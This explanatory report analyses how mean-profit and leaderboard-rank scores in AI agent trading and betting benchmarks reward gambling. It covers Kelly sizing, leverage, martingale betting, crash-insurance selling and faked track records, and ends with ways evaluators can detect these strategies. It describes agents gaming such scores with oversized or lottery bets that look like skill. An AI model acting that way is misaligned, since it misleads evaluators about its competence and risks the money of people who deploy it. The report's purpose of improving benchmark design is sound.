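# How profit and rank scores reward gambling by AI agents

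## What are profit and rank scores, and what counts as gambling on them?

A profit score is the money an AI agent makes in a test, and a rank score is its place among the agents that took the same test. In this report, an AI agent is a language model that uses software tools over many steps to do things like read data, write programs, place orders and send emails. Researchers have had such agents trade cryptocurrency, bet on football matches and run a vending machine. None of these tests has a maximum mark, because an account balance can always be higher.

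Without a ceiling on the score, luck affects the result much more. A lucky guess in an exam adds a point, while a lucky bet can multiply an account several times over and put a weak agent ahead of a competent one. An agent scored this way is gambling when it stakes money without knowledge that makes the bets profitable, or stakes far more than that knowledge supports. This definition depends on the bets and not the motive, so an agent can gamble without meaning to.

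### From a balance to a score

Suppose a model gets $10,000 to trade for a month. Each complete attempt is called a run, or sometimes a "seed". Runs of the same model differ by chance because the model's decisions vary and, in a live market, so do the prices. Say five runs end with $13,000, $9,500, $9,000, $8,500 and $8,000.

The simplest score is the final balance of one run. If the organisers ran the model only once and happened to get the best of these results, they would record it as a trader that made 30 percent in a month. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a contest of this kind, Alpha Arena, in which six models each traded $10,000 of real money in a single live season, and warns that early successes may be luck. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), Jim Moran, a co-founder of the data company YipitData, thinks most public experiments of this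 sort are still too short and noisy for firm conclusions.

A mean-profit score averages the final profit over several runs. The five balances above average $9,600, so the same model shows a loss of $400 on this score. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* uses this kind of score. Each agent starts with $500, manages a simulated vending machine for a year, and is told that only its final bank balance counts. The leaderboard gives the average of five runs. Nobody knows the highest balance an agent could reach. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short description by a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate of roughly $63,000 a year for a strong human strategy, but this is a guess at good play, not an upper limit.

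A leaderboard rank doesn't show how far apart the agents' scores are. In September 2026 Andon Labs listed GPT-6 Astra first with $15,515, Claude Opus 5 second with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 third with $10,937. The gap between first and second was more than $4,300, while the gap between second and third was only $245, far less than the margins the leaderboard gave for those two scores ($2,094 and $1,181). Both gaps count as one place. A winner-take-all ranking rewards only first place, so an agent gains nothing by finishing second instead of last.

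### The basic terms

An agent's bankroll is the money it has to bet or trade with in a test. Its return is the gain or loss as a percentage of the starting bankroll, so an agent that turns $10,000 into $13,000 has a return of 30 percent.

Edge is the expected profit per unit staked. If a $100 bet pays back $210 when it wins, and the chance of winning is 50 percent, the expected return is $105 and the edge is 5 percent. An agent has a positive edge only if it knows something that the odds or prices do not reflect. Bookmakers set odds that pay slightly less than fair value, so a bettor with no special knowledge has a negative edge. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had five models bet through a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League football season. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3 percent, so a bettor with no information would lose around 5 pence of every pound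 staked. All five models predicted the results of the bets they placed less accurately than the odds did, which is fairly direct evidence that none of them had an edge overall.

Leverage means holding a position larger than one's own money, which multiplies gains and losses. In a trade that Nof1 published, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,260 in its account and took a position of 0.62 bitcoin, worth about $67,000. The contract required a deposit of only a twentieth of that value. The price rose 2.6 percent and the position gained $1,756, or 17 percent of the account. If the price had fallen 3.8 percent instead, the exchange could have forcibly closed the position, at a loss of about a quarter of the account.

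Ruin is the loss of the whole bankroll, after which the agent cannot recover within the run. Grady and colleagues report that six of the 25 football runs ended in ruin. Drawdown is the fall in a bankroll from its highest point so far. A bankroll that climbs from $10,000 to $16,000 and then drops to $12,000 has a drawdown of $4,000, or 25 percent, even though the run is 20 percent in profit.

An agent's mean result is its total divided by the number of runs, and its median is the middle result. Suppose one agent ends four runs with nothing and a fifth with $60,000, while another ends all five with $11,000. The first has a mean of $12,000 and a median of zero, while the second has a mean and median of $11,000. A score based on mean profit ranks the first agent higher, even though anyone who hired it for a single run would most likely lose everything. Andon Labs lets readers of its leaderboard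 switch to the geometric mean (here, the fifth root of the product of the five balances), which is zero if any balance is zero.

A risk-adjusted score lowers the credit for profit according to the risk the agent took to earn it. The best known is the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare funds. Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, gives it as

$$SR = \frac{\bar R_p - \bar r_f}{\sigma_p}$$

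where $\bar R_p$ is the average return of the portfolio, $\bar r_f$ is the average return on a risk-free asset over the same period, and $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the portfolio's returns, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average. Suppose an agent's monthly returns are +5, −1, +5 and −1 percent. The average is 2 percent and the standard deviation is 3 percent. If a risk-free deposit pays 0.2 percent a month, the Sharpe ratio is (2 − 0.2) / 3 = 0.6. The formula treats a large gain and a large loss as equally risky, and Kidd cautions that it does not suit investments with lopsided returns. Most forms of gambling have exactly such returns.

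### Three forms of gambling

Three ways of betting are common in tests of this kind. Suppose three agents each use a different one, starting with $10,000 and betting at fair odds, so that none has an edge and skill doesn't affect the result. Over very many runs, each agent's final balance averages $10,000, but the spread around that average differs between agents.

Oversized bets risk a large share of the bankroll, and with leverage an agent can risk more than it has. Suppose an agent starts with $10,000 and stakes half its bankroll on each of ten fair, even-money coin tosses. The typical run has five wins and five losses and ends with about $2,370, because a 50 percent loss takes away more than a 50 percent gain restores. About one run in six makes a profit. One run in 1,024 wins every toss and ends with roughly $577,000. Most runs therefore end well below the starting sum, while a few end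 far above it. An agent with a real edge can get a similar spread of results if it stakes far above the Kelly fraction, the share of the bankroll that gives the fastest expected long-run growth.

Martingale betting raises the stake after each loss so that one win recovers everything. An agent might start with a stake of just under $10 and double it after every losing toss, so that the first win recovers the losses and adds a profit of just under $10. Ten losses in a row, which happen on average in one of every 1,024 sequences, exhaust the $10,000. If the agent plays until it has collected 100 of these profits, about 91 percent of its runs end near $10,980, and the other 9 percent end with less than $1,000. This is tail risk, the risk of a rare, very large loss that a short record is unlikely to show.

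A lottery strategy usually loses but occasionally wins a very large amount. An agent that puts all its money on a one-in-a-hundred outcome, at odds that pay a hundred times the stake, has a 99% chance of ending with nothing and a 1% chance of ending with $1 million. Lottery strategies overlap with oversized betting. For example, staking everything on each of seven coin tosses in a row is also a lottery strategy, with a 1-in-128 chance of ending with $1.28 million.

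Which of these looks good depends on the score. Over a handful of runs, the martingale bettor will usually look steady and mildly profitable. The lottery player will look very bad in nearly every run, but a winning run will make it look better than any other player.

### Why results spread widely

A wide spread of final balances has at least three possible causes. One is that the agent picked a risky strategy because the score rewards it. For instance, an agent in second place on the last day of a winner-take-all contest can stake everything without risking a lower score, and it may work this out.

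Or the agent may simply size its bets badly. Grady and colleagues describe a run in which the model Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct program for calculating cautious stakes but never used it, because its calls to the betting tool kept failing because of formatting errors. The run ended with an accidental bet of about £114,000, or 98 percent of the remaining bankroll, on a match between Burnley and Luton. (The paper scales all bankrolls to a start of £100,000.) From the account records alone, that bet would look like a reckless attempt to win big, and a reader would need the log of the agent's reasoning and actions to see that it was a mistake.

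The task itself can also require risk. A shopkeeper has to buy stock before selling any. The football test requires agents to bet at least once every matchday, although it accepts bets of a penny, and one GPT-5.4 run resorted to those after finding that it could not beat the market. In Nof1's early trials, trading fees cancelled out the models' small gains, so the company introduced leverage and encouraged fewer, larger positions. Some of the risk in its contest therefore came from the organisers' choices.

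### Selection without intent

The incentive to gamble matters even if no agent ever responds to it, because whoever takes a model from the top of a leaderboard is choosing on results alone. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) makes this argument about firms. Firms that make profits survive, whatever reasoning, if any, produced those profits, and the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" instead of to careful people who gather facts. The paper gives the example of a racetrack where, if enough people bet at random, somebody will pick the winner of all eight races.

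The football results allow a rough calculation of how often this could happen with real models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average return of −66.0 percent over its five runs, fourth among the five models that Grady and colleagues compared, but its best run made 33.7 percent. Only one run by any other model did better, a GPT-5.4 run that made 34.1 percent. If a contest picked one of each model's five runs at random, Gemini 3.1 Pro would win whenever its best run was picked and GPT-5.4's best run was not. The probability of that is 1/5 × 4/5, or 16 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's other four runs all lost too much to win. So a model that lost two thirds of its money on average would come first in about one contest in six, whatever its reasons for betting as it did.

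Very high scores can even be worse evidence of skill than fairly high ones. In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms whose performance was the sum of skill, either high or low, and luck. In every period, new firms replaced the worst tenth. When luck followed a bell curve, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When luck came from a long-tailed distribution, where extreme values are much more common, and each firm kept the luck it started with, the share rose at first and then sank back towards one half. By then only firms with extreme results had survived, and luck alone could produce such results. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* finds that among forecasters, too, correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Its evidence comes from a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts.

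Unlike the firms in the simulation, an agent with a lottery strategy chooses how much risk to take, and it gives itself the long-tailed luck that hides skill. Denrell and colleagues also found that selection worked despite the long tail when they drew fresh luck in every period. The share of skilled firms then kept rising, because a firm had to pass many separate tests to survive. An agent scored on its mean over five runs doesn't have to pass repeated tests, because one enormous win can outweigh four failures.

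## Why does a mean-profit score favour betting everything?

A mean-profit score counts every dollar equally, whether the agent earned it steadily over many runs or in one enormous win. If an agent has an edge, each extra dollar it stakes raises its expected profit, so its expected score is highest when it stakes everything. But an agent that keeps staking everything goes broke in almost every run.

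### Ten tosses of a favourable coin

Suppose an agent starts with $10,000 and bets on ten tosses of a coin. Each bet pays even money, and the agent picks the right side 60 percent of the time, so its expected profit on each bet is 20 percent of the amount it bets.

If the agent stakes its whole bankroll every time, it doubles its money with each win and goes broke at its first loss. The probability of winning all ten tosses is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent, and in those runs the agent ends with $10.24 million. The mean final balance is 0.00605 × $10.24 million, or about $61,900. This is about 6.2 (1.2¹⁰) times the starting sum, because each toss multiplies the expected balance by 1.2.

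Now suppose the agent always stakes 20 percent of its bankroll. A win multiplies it by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8, so the expected balance grows by 4 percent per toss, and the mean after ten tosses is 1.04¹⁰, or 1.48 times the starting balance. The median run has six wins and four losses and ends at 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or 1.22 times the starting balance. Even ten losses in a row would leave the agent with $1,074.

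| Share of bankroll staked | Mean final balance | Median final balance | Chance of a profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12,190 | $11,623 | 63% |
| 20% | $14,802 | $12,231 | 63% |
| 40% | $21,589 | $9,758 | 38% |
| 50% | $25,937 | $7,119 | 38% |
| 100% | $61,917 | $0 | 0.6% |

The mean keeps rising with the stake, while the median is highest at 20 percent. An agent that stakes 40 percent has a higher mean than one that stakes 20 percent, although it loses money in most runs. The 20 percent bettor would have to win all ten tosses to match the expected score of the agent that stakes everything.

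The mean favours large stakes whatever has happened so far in the game, because the next toss adds an average of 20 cents for each dollar staked. Without this edge, the mean would give the agent no reason to bet.

### Where the Kelly fraction comes from

The 20 percent stake comes from a formula by John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), he imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private, sometimes inaccurate wire while he can still bet at the original odds. Kelly noted that the gambler would maximise his expected capital by betting all of it each time, but that if he did this indefinitely he would go broke with probability one. So Kelly instead worked out how to maximise the rate at which the money grows.

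Let $p$ be the probability of winning an even-money bet and $f$ the fraction of the bankroll that the gambler stakes each time. After $N$ bets, $W$ of them wins, a starting bankroll of $B_0$ has become

$$B_N = B_0\,(1+f)^{W}(1-f)^{N-W}$$

The wins and losses multiply, so their logarithms add up. Taking the logarithm of $B_N/B_0$ and dividing by $N$ gives the log growth per bet. Over many bets the share of wins approaches $p$, and the log growth per bet approaches its expected value:

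$$g(f) = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

To find the best fraction, set the derivative to zero:

$$\frac{p}{1+f} - \frac{1-p}{1-f} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f^* = 2p-1$$

The second derivative is negative for every $f$ between 0 and 1, so this is a maximum. With $p = 0.6$, the Kelly fraction is 20 percent, and the bankroll grows by about 2 percent per toss in the long run. Long-run growth falls to zero at a stake of about 39 percent, and above that the bankroll shrinks, even though every bet has a positive expected profit.

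For bets that don't pay even money, the Kelly fraction is the edge divided by the odds. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) gives an example in which every bet has a 14 percent edge. The Kelly stake is 14 percent of the bankroll at even money but only 2.8 percent at odds of 5–1, because the bettor loses more often.

Kelly's main result was that, at fair odds, the highest possible growth rate equals the rate at which the wire carries information. For the 60 percent coin, this is about 0.029 bits per toss. An agent that is right only half the time has no information, and its Kelly fraction is zero. Because of this link between growth and information, Grady and colleagues defined the reward in their football test as the change in the logarithm of the bankroll.

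### Leverage

An agent that can borrow isn't limited to staking 100 percent. Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, works out what happens when an investor holds a risky asset at constant leverage. Let $m$ be the asset's excess drift, meaning its average yearly return above the safe interest rate, and let $s$ be its volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly return. The investor holds $L$ dollars of the asset for each dollar of their own and keeps rebalancing so that $L$ stays the same. Leaving out the safe interest, expected wealth grows at a rate of $Lm$ per year, while log growth is

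$$g(L) = Lm - \frac{L^2 s^2}{2}$$

The term is subtracted because a gain and a loss of equal percentage don't cancel out. If a price rises 10 percent and then falls 10 percent, the investor has 99 percent of the money left. With a leverage of 2, each move becomes 20 percent, and 96 percent is left. Doubling the leverage quadruples the loss from 1 percent to 4 percent, which is why $L$ is squared.

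Log growth is highest at a leverage of $L = m/s^2$, where $m$ is the drift and $s$ is the volatility. With a drift of 5 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, that is 0.05/0.04 = 1.25, which gives log growth of about 3.1 percent a year. Log growth is negative above a leverage of 2.5, but expected wealth keeps rising with leverage without limit. At a leverage of 5, expected wealth grows at a rate of 25 percent a year, while log growth is −25 percent a year. An investor who starts with $10,000 and maintains that leverage for ten years has a mean final balance of about $121,800 and a median of about $820.

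Peters warns that the formula probably overstates the best leverage, since it ignores trading costs and assumes the investor knows $m$ and $s$ exactly. Peters and Adamou (2011), in *Leverage efficiency*, tested constant leverage on daily closing prices of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1955 to 2017. The best leverage was close to 1, the level at which the investor borrows nothing.

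### Expected means and reported means

The coin table shows expected means, which are averages over infinitely many runs. A leaderboard shows the mean of only a few runs, which can be very different from the expected mean.

Over five runs, an agent that stakes everything on every toss has about a 97 percent chance of going broke in all five, which gives it a reported mean balance of zero. In the other 3 percent of cases, it nearly always wins exactly one run, and its mean balance on the leaderboard is $2,048,000. The expected mean of $61,917 is far from both results. The agent would need 115 runs to have an even chance of winning at least one.

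So the expected mean and the reported mean reward different behaviour. An agent that maximises its expected score should stake everything, but a developer who wants a good result from five runs should prefer the 20 percent bettor, which will have the higher reported mean about 97 percent of the time.

I think the expected mean matters most in training, where a model can attempt a task thousands of times and the rare wins occur.

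Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, normally maximises expected total reward. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows where this can lead, using a bet on a fair coin that adds 50 percent to the stake or takes away 40 percent. The expected gain is 5 percent of the stake per round, so staking everything gives the highest expected total. But an agent that stakes everything has 1.5 × 0.6 = 90 percent of its money left after one win and one loss, and in a simulation all ten agents that did so ended close to zero. Agents trained on this game with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, bet less destructively but still ended below their starting sum. Staking a quarter of the bankroll each round, the fraction given by Kelly's method, would have made it grow.

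Adding runs closes the gap between the two means very slowly. Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, simulated investments whose expected value grew by 5 percent per unit of time while the typical investment shrank by 5 percent. They averaged groups of between 1 and 1,024 investments. Each group's average usually followed the expected value at first, then fell towards the typical result. According to a curve they fitted to the data, doubling the group size delayed a large gap between the group's average and the expected value by only about 2.7 units of time. In a long test, averaging ten runs is therefore hardly better than averaging five for estimating the expected mean.

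### Fresh money and forgiven debts

Each run of a test starts with fresh money, so a loss in one run does not affect the next. If no run can end below zero, the agent has limited loss, meaning it can lose at most its starting bankroll, however recklessly it bets.

Kelly considered a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He concluded that the gambler should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected profit. The weekly results add up instead of multiplying, so over enough weeks he would be certain to get ahead of anyone who divided the dollar differently. A mean-profit score adds up runs in the same way, so staking everything is the right strategy for a mean over a very large number of runs, even though it would be a terrible strategy for a single account. Peters similarly points out that an investment manager who shares in the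 gains but isn't liable for the losses has an incentive to use too much leverage.

An agent that can bet only its own money can't expect a profit without an edge, even though its losses are limited. It can expect one if it is allowed to borrow and the simulator forgives its debts. Suppose an agent with no edge uses its $10,000 to hold a position worth $50,000, and the price is equally likely to rise or fall by 40 percent before the agent can trade again. The agent ends with $30,000 if the price rises and owes $10,000 if it falls. If the simulator records the debt, the average final balance is $10,000, so the expected profit is zero. Replacing the debt with a zero balance raises the average to $15,000 and the expected profit to $5,000.

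More generally, if the agent starts with $B$, uses leverage $L$ and faces an equal chance of a rise or fall of $x$, its expected profit is $B(Lx-1)/2$ when $Lx$ exceeds 1. Raising the leverage from 5 to 10 in the example triples the expected profit to $15,000, and a $500 trading fee would barely reduce it.

A simulator can mostly prevent this by closing a position as soon as losses use up the agent's own money, although a sudden price jump can still leave a debt. In their S&P 500 test, Peters and Adamou declared an investment bankrupt once its value fell below zero and did not let it recover. Outside a simulator the debt is real, and Ziemba points out that people who bet with borrowed money can lose much more than they started with.

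### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued against Kelly's rule for decades, including in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (Samuelson, 2011), first published in 1979. His basic objection was that maximising the logarithm of wealth is one preference among many.

Economists describe a person's attitude to risk with a utility function, which assigns a value to each amount of wealth. The person then chooses the bet with the highest expected utility. Kelly's rule is the best choice for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. But someone who values every dollar equally should stake everything on the 60 percent coin, and someone whose utility is −1 divided by wealth should stake only about 10 percent. Neither is making an error, and each should stake the same fraction whether they play ten tosses or a thousand.

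The usual reply is based on long-run growth. Kelly showed that a gambler who bets the Kelly fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who bets any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. Samuelson accepted this but objected that finishing ahead nearly every time doesn't guarantee a higher expected utility, because the exceptions can involve enormous sums. In 99.4 percent of runs of the ten-toss game, the agent that bets 20 percent finishes ahead of the agent that bets everything, yet its mean is less than a quarter of the other agent's.

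A strategy that is better in the long run can also take many bets to pull ahead, as *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* argues for risky investments. With the 60 percent coin, someone staking 20 percent needs roughly a thousand tosses to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead of someone staking 10 percent. Ziemba, who defends Kelly's rule in practice, agrees that Samuelson's points are correct in theory. He describes a simulation of 700 bets, each with a 14 percent edge, repeated 1,000 times from a starting sum of $1,000. The median Kelly bettor finished with $17,269, but the unluckiest had $18. Bettors who staked half the Kelly fraction had a median of $8,043 and a worst result of $145.

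Eden, Larry Samuelson (not Paul) and Steiner take the objection further in *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (2025). They prove that for most utility functions, the best choice over a long horizon depends on outcomes that the investor will almost certainly never see. Depending on the utility function, the investor can end up making choices that almost surely disappoint in the hope of extraordinary wealth, or choices that rule out extraordinary wealth for fear of ruin.

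Samuelson's objection also applies to mean profit, because a mean-profit score reflects one particular preference, that of someone indifferent to risk. That preference can be reasonable for a company that runs thousands of small, independent accounts and pools the results. It makes much less sense for someone who gives an agent one account for a single run.

### How people bet on a 60 percent coin

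In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) had 61 people play a version of the coin game for real money. Most were economics and finance students or young finance professionals. Each received $25 and had 30 minutes to bet on a simulated coin that they were told would land heads 60 percent of the time. Players could stake any amount on heads or tails. They kept their final balance up to a limit of $250, which they learned about only when a bet could bring them to it.

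In the researchers' simulations, a player who steadily staked between 10 and 20 percent on heads had about a 95 percent chance of reaching the limit. Only 21 percent of the real players reached it. Another 28 percent went broke, and a third finished with less than they started with. The average payout was $91, compared with almost $240 for steady betting. Eighteen players staked everything on a single toss, and 41 bet on tails at least once. The average stake was a sensible 15 percent of the bankroll, but players switched erratically between small and very large bets. Only five had heard of the Kelly formula, and one of them only broke even after about 100 tosses.

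The incentive in a mean-profit score can't explain these results, because the payout limit removed it. A player who staked everything on heads every time would have needed four wins in a row to collect $250. That had a 13 percent chance of happening, so the average payout would have been about $32. Even someone who cared only about the expected payout should therefore have bet steadily. Haghani and Dewey did not test other payment rules, so their experiment is evidence that people size bets badly but provides little evidence about how they respond to a reward for risk.

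The researchers estimated that a player could fit 300 tosses into the half hour. Without the limit, staking 20 percent each time would give a mean of about $3.2 million and a median of $10,504. Staking everything each time would give a mean of about $14 trillion trillion, but the chance of surviving all 300 tosses would be less than one in 10⁶⁶.

The betting records and interviews after the game also showed that quite a few players thought martingale betting was the best approach.

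## How can martingale betting look like steady skill?

Martingale betting wins nearly every time, which may be why so many people take it for a sound method.

### A hundred winning cycles

To restate the earlier example of martingale betting on a fair coin in whole units, suppose the agent has a bankroll of 1,023 units and a first stake of 1. A cycle ends with the first win or after ten losses in a row, which use up the bankroll because the ten stakes (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512) add up to 1,023.

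A cycle that contains a win always makes 1 unit. If the agent loses three times, for example, it is down 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units, and the fourth bet wins 8. The cycle fails only if all ten bets lose, which has a probability of 1/1024 and costs 1,023 units. The expected profit per cycle is

$$\frac{1023}{1024}\times 1 \;-\; \frac{1}{1024}\times 1023 = 0$$

As before, about 90.7 percent of agents, or (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰, get through 100 cycles without a failure. They end with 1,123 units, a profit of 9.8 percent. The others keep only their earlier winnings, which average about 49 units.

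A failed cycle ends the run, so a survivor's record consists of 100 gains of exactly 1 unit, with a standard deviation of zero. The true standard deviation of a cycle, counting the rare failure, is about 32 units, or 3 percent of the starting bankroll. Nobody can calculate that figure from the survivor's results, because they include no failures.

A bookmaker's margin makes little difference to how often this works. If the agent wins 47.5 percent of its even-money bets, it has an edge of −5 percent and loses nearly 6 percent of its bankroll on average over 100 cycles, but 85 percent of runs end with the same smooth profit of 9.8 percent.

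### Selling crash insurance

Traders can get a similar pattern without doubling their bets by selling insurance against a market crash, usually as a put option. The buyer pays a premium, and if the price is below an agreed level when the option expires, the seller pays the difference. If the agreed level is well below today's price, the seller usually keeps the premium and pays nothing.

Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, calculated what this would have earned an imaginary hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners. (A hedge fund is a lightly regulated investment pool, usually for wealthy or institutional investors.) From 1992 to 1999 the fund sold put options on the S&P 500 at actual market prices. The options had agreed levels about 7 percent below the index and at most three months to expiry.

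| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Losing months (of 96) | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

The fund's first trade shows where the money came from. In December 1991, with the index at 387 and $10 million of capital, the fund sold 2,300 contracts with an agreed level of 360, for premiums of about $1.06 million. A month later the index had risen to 419, the options had lost most of their value, and the fund had made $805,000. But each contract covered 100 times the index, so if the index had fallen 20 percent from 387 by expiry, the fund would have lost about $10.5 million, more than all its capital. The index had fallen about 20 percent in a single day in October 1987, but nothing similar happened between 1992 and 1999.

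The fund's record is less smooth than the martingale bettor's. Its monthly returns varied more than the index's, and it lost about 32 percent over August and September 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt. It then gained 27 percent in October and 22.8 percent in November, and finished the year up 87.3 percent. An investor could easily have taken the recovery as a sign that the manager stayed calm in a crisis.

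Unlike betting on a fair coin, selling crash insurance can make money on average, if buyers pay more than the expected losses. Lo notes that catastrophe reinsurers take on this kind of risk as a legitimate business, but they know the likely losses and hold reserves to match. The imaginary fund's investors would see only its returns, and they couldn't tell from eight years without a severe crash whether the premiums were high enough.

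Andrew Weisman's *Informationless Investing and Hedge Fund Performance Measurement Bias* (2002) named such strategies "informationless investing". Brown, Gallagher and colleagues (2004) explain in *Informationless Trading* that these strategies, which include selling options and doubling after losses, use only public information and can appear to improve returns without necessarily giving the investor anything of value. In the paper's simulation of a year of doubling in a stock market, 99.61 percent of traders survived. The survivors had a Sharpe ratio of 1.96, compared with 0.05 for all traders together.

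A real-life example is Nick Leeson, a trader at the British bank Barings. In his memoir, Leeson describes doubling his positions through the spring of 1993 until a rising market turned a £6 million loss into a profit that July. He felt he had succeeded by holding his nerve. Barings collapsed in 1995 under the losses he later built up.

### How much growth an agent can fake

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, proved that a manager with no skill can imitate any series of above-market returns, with a probability of success that depends only on the total growth. The manager doesn't have to use doubling or crash insurance to do this.

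Suppose a manager has $100 and wants to show a 10 percent gain this year, ignoring interest. The manager sells 110 tickets that each pay $1 if an event with a 1-in-11 chance happens. At a fair price of 1/11 of a dollar, the tickets bring in $10. The account now holds $110, exactly enough to pay every ticket holder. There is a 10/11 chance, or 91 percent, that the event doesn't happen and the manager keeps the $110, but if it does happen, the ticket holders take all of it.

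The same method works for any growth factor $g$. A manager with $w$ dollars sells $gw$ tickets on an event with probability $1 - 1/g$, and ends with $gw$ dollars with probability $1/g$. No other set of fair bets gives a higher chance of reaching $gw$ dollars. Fair bets leave the average final balance equal to the starting sum, and the balance can't fall below zero, so if more than $1/g$ of managers multiplied their money by $g$, the average would exceed the starting sum.

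The martingale bettor comes close to this limit. A bettor without an edge has at most a 91.1 percent chance of growing its money by a factor of 1,123/1,023, or 1.098, and the martingale bettor does so 90.7 percent of the time. It falls slightly short of the limit because an agent that fails keeps its earlier winnings.

A manager who repeats the trick every year must succeed every year, so the probabilities multiply. For a yearly excess return of $a$ over $T$ years, the chance of success is $1/(1+a)^T$:

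| Excess return per year | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 97% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 95% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 91% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 83% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reports don't help. If the manager has to report every day, they can sell far fewer tickets each day and imitate a steady gain. The chance of lasting the year with a 10 percent gain is still 91 percent.

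The proof assumes that the manager can sell bets of any probability at a fair price, stake the whole fund on them, and keep them secret from investors. Large options markets come fairly close to this. A betting or trading test for AI agents may have high fees, a narrow choice of bets or a limit on stakes, any of which lowers the chance that the strategy will succeed. The proof doesn't require intent to deceive, and Foster and Young note that a manager who sincerely but wrongly believes in their own skill has the same reasons to trade this way as a con artist.

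### Rewards based only on the record

Foster and Young show that if pay depends only on the record of returns and is never negative, an unskilled manager can expect at least $1/g$ of what a skilled manager earns, because the unskilled manager can produce the same record with probability $1/g$. For an excess return of 3 percent a year over ten years, this minimum is 74 percent of the skilled manager's pay.

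Paying the manager only at the end doesn't solve this, because the chance of a clean ten-year record stays the same. Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund doesn't help much either. An unskilled manager's stake is in a fair bet, so its expected value doesn't change, and the manager still collects fees from other investors.

A penalty large enough to deter an unskilled manager who fakes a good record also deters a skilled one, at least if the faker is indifferent to risk. Suppose a manager has to deposit $1 million and forfeits it if the fund fails within five years. A manager who can really earn 10 percent a year above the market could have grown that deposit to $1.61 million alone, and so will accept the contract only if it pays more than $610,000. An unskilled manager who fakes the same record has a 62 percent chance of getting the payment and a 38 percent chance of losing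 the deposit, and so also breaks even at $610,000.

The argument about penalties doesn't carry over well to tests of AI agents. An agent in a benchmark has no private account in which its deposit could have earned more, and it can't turn the contract down. Designers can therefore punish ruin as harshly as they like. Foster and Young (2010) also distinguish pay from measurement in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*. They find that unskilled managers can exploit any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance, even one with postponed or recoverable bonuses, whereas some measures of performance can't be manipulated.

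Skilled managers can fake returns too. In the model in *Rewarding trading skills without inducing gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015), managers sometimes give up profitable trades for loss-making ones with hidden tail risk, because these temporarily make them look more skilled. Impatient managers are more likely to do this. Makarov and Plantin are more hopeful about contracts than Foster and Young, and propose long-term ones that deter this behaviour by adjusting when the manager gets paid. However, they want to stop skilled managers from gambling, whereas Foster and Young want to keep out unskilled ones.

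### What can expose the strategy

The easiest check is to look at the balance between reporting dates. The martingale bettor's record is smooth only because it leaves out what happens within a cycle. About half of the agents that survive 100 cycles lose seven or more bets in a row at some point, which puts them down at least 127 units, an eighth of the starting bankroll. About 9 percent of survivors lose nine in a row and then stake their last 512 units on the next toss. Checking the balance after every bet would reveal these losses, but it wouldn't catch the ticket seller, who can show a smooth gain every day until the fund collapses.

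A log of individual bets is better evidence. A surviving martingale bettor wins about 100 tosses, loses about 100, and doubles its stake after every loss. At even money, that win rate is no sign of an edge. Brown and colleagues used daily trading records to test whether 40 successful Australian share managers increased their positions after losses. They found evidence that individual managers engaged in informationless trading, particularly those who worked in teams within large, decentralised firms and received annual bonuses.

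Buying more after a loss isn't proof of gambling, since a trader may have good reason to think a cheaper share is a better bargain. An investor who saw every trade could also miss the risk, because a log can be too complicated to interpret. Lo invented a second fund that trades only ordinary shares, in 500 different stocks, and publishes all its positions. It holds 5,850 shares of one stock at a price of $40.25, and a week later, after the price has dropped to $36.50, it holds 33,013. The fund is following a formula that reproduces the gains and losses of selling crash insurance on the stock, but its trades look like those of a manager buying shares when they are cheap.

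An evaluator can also run a stress scenario, which calculates what would happen to an account in a crash or a long losing streak. For Capital Decimation Partners' first trade, a 20 percent fall in the index is enough to reveal the danger. The scenario has to cover the agent's later decisions as well as its open positions, because a martingale bettor can lose only 1 unit on its open bet at the start of a cycle. The danger appears only if the evaluator makes the agent lose ten times in a row and watches what it does. An evaluator can do this in a simulator but not in a live market, and an AI agent that doesn't follow a fixed rule might act differently the next time.

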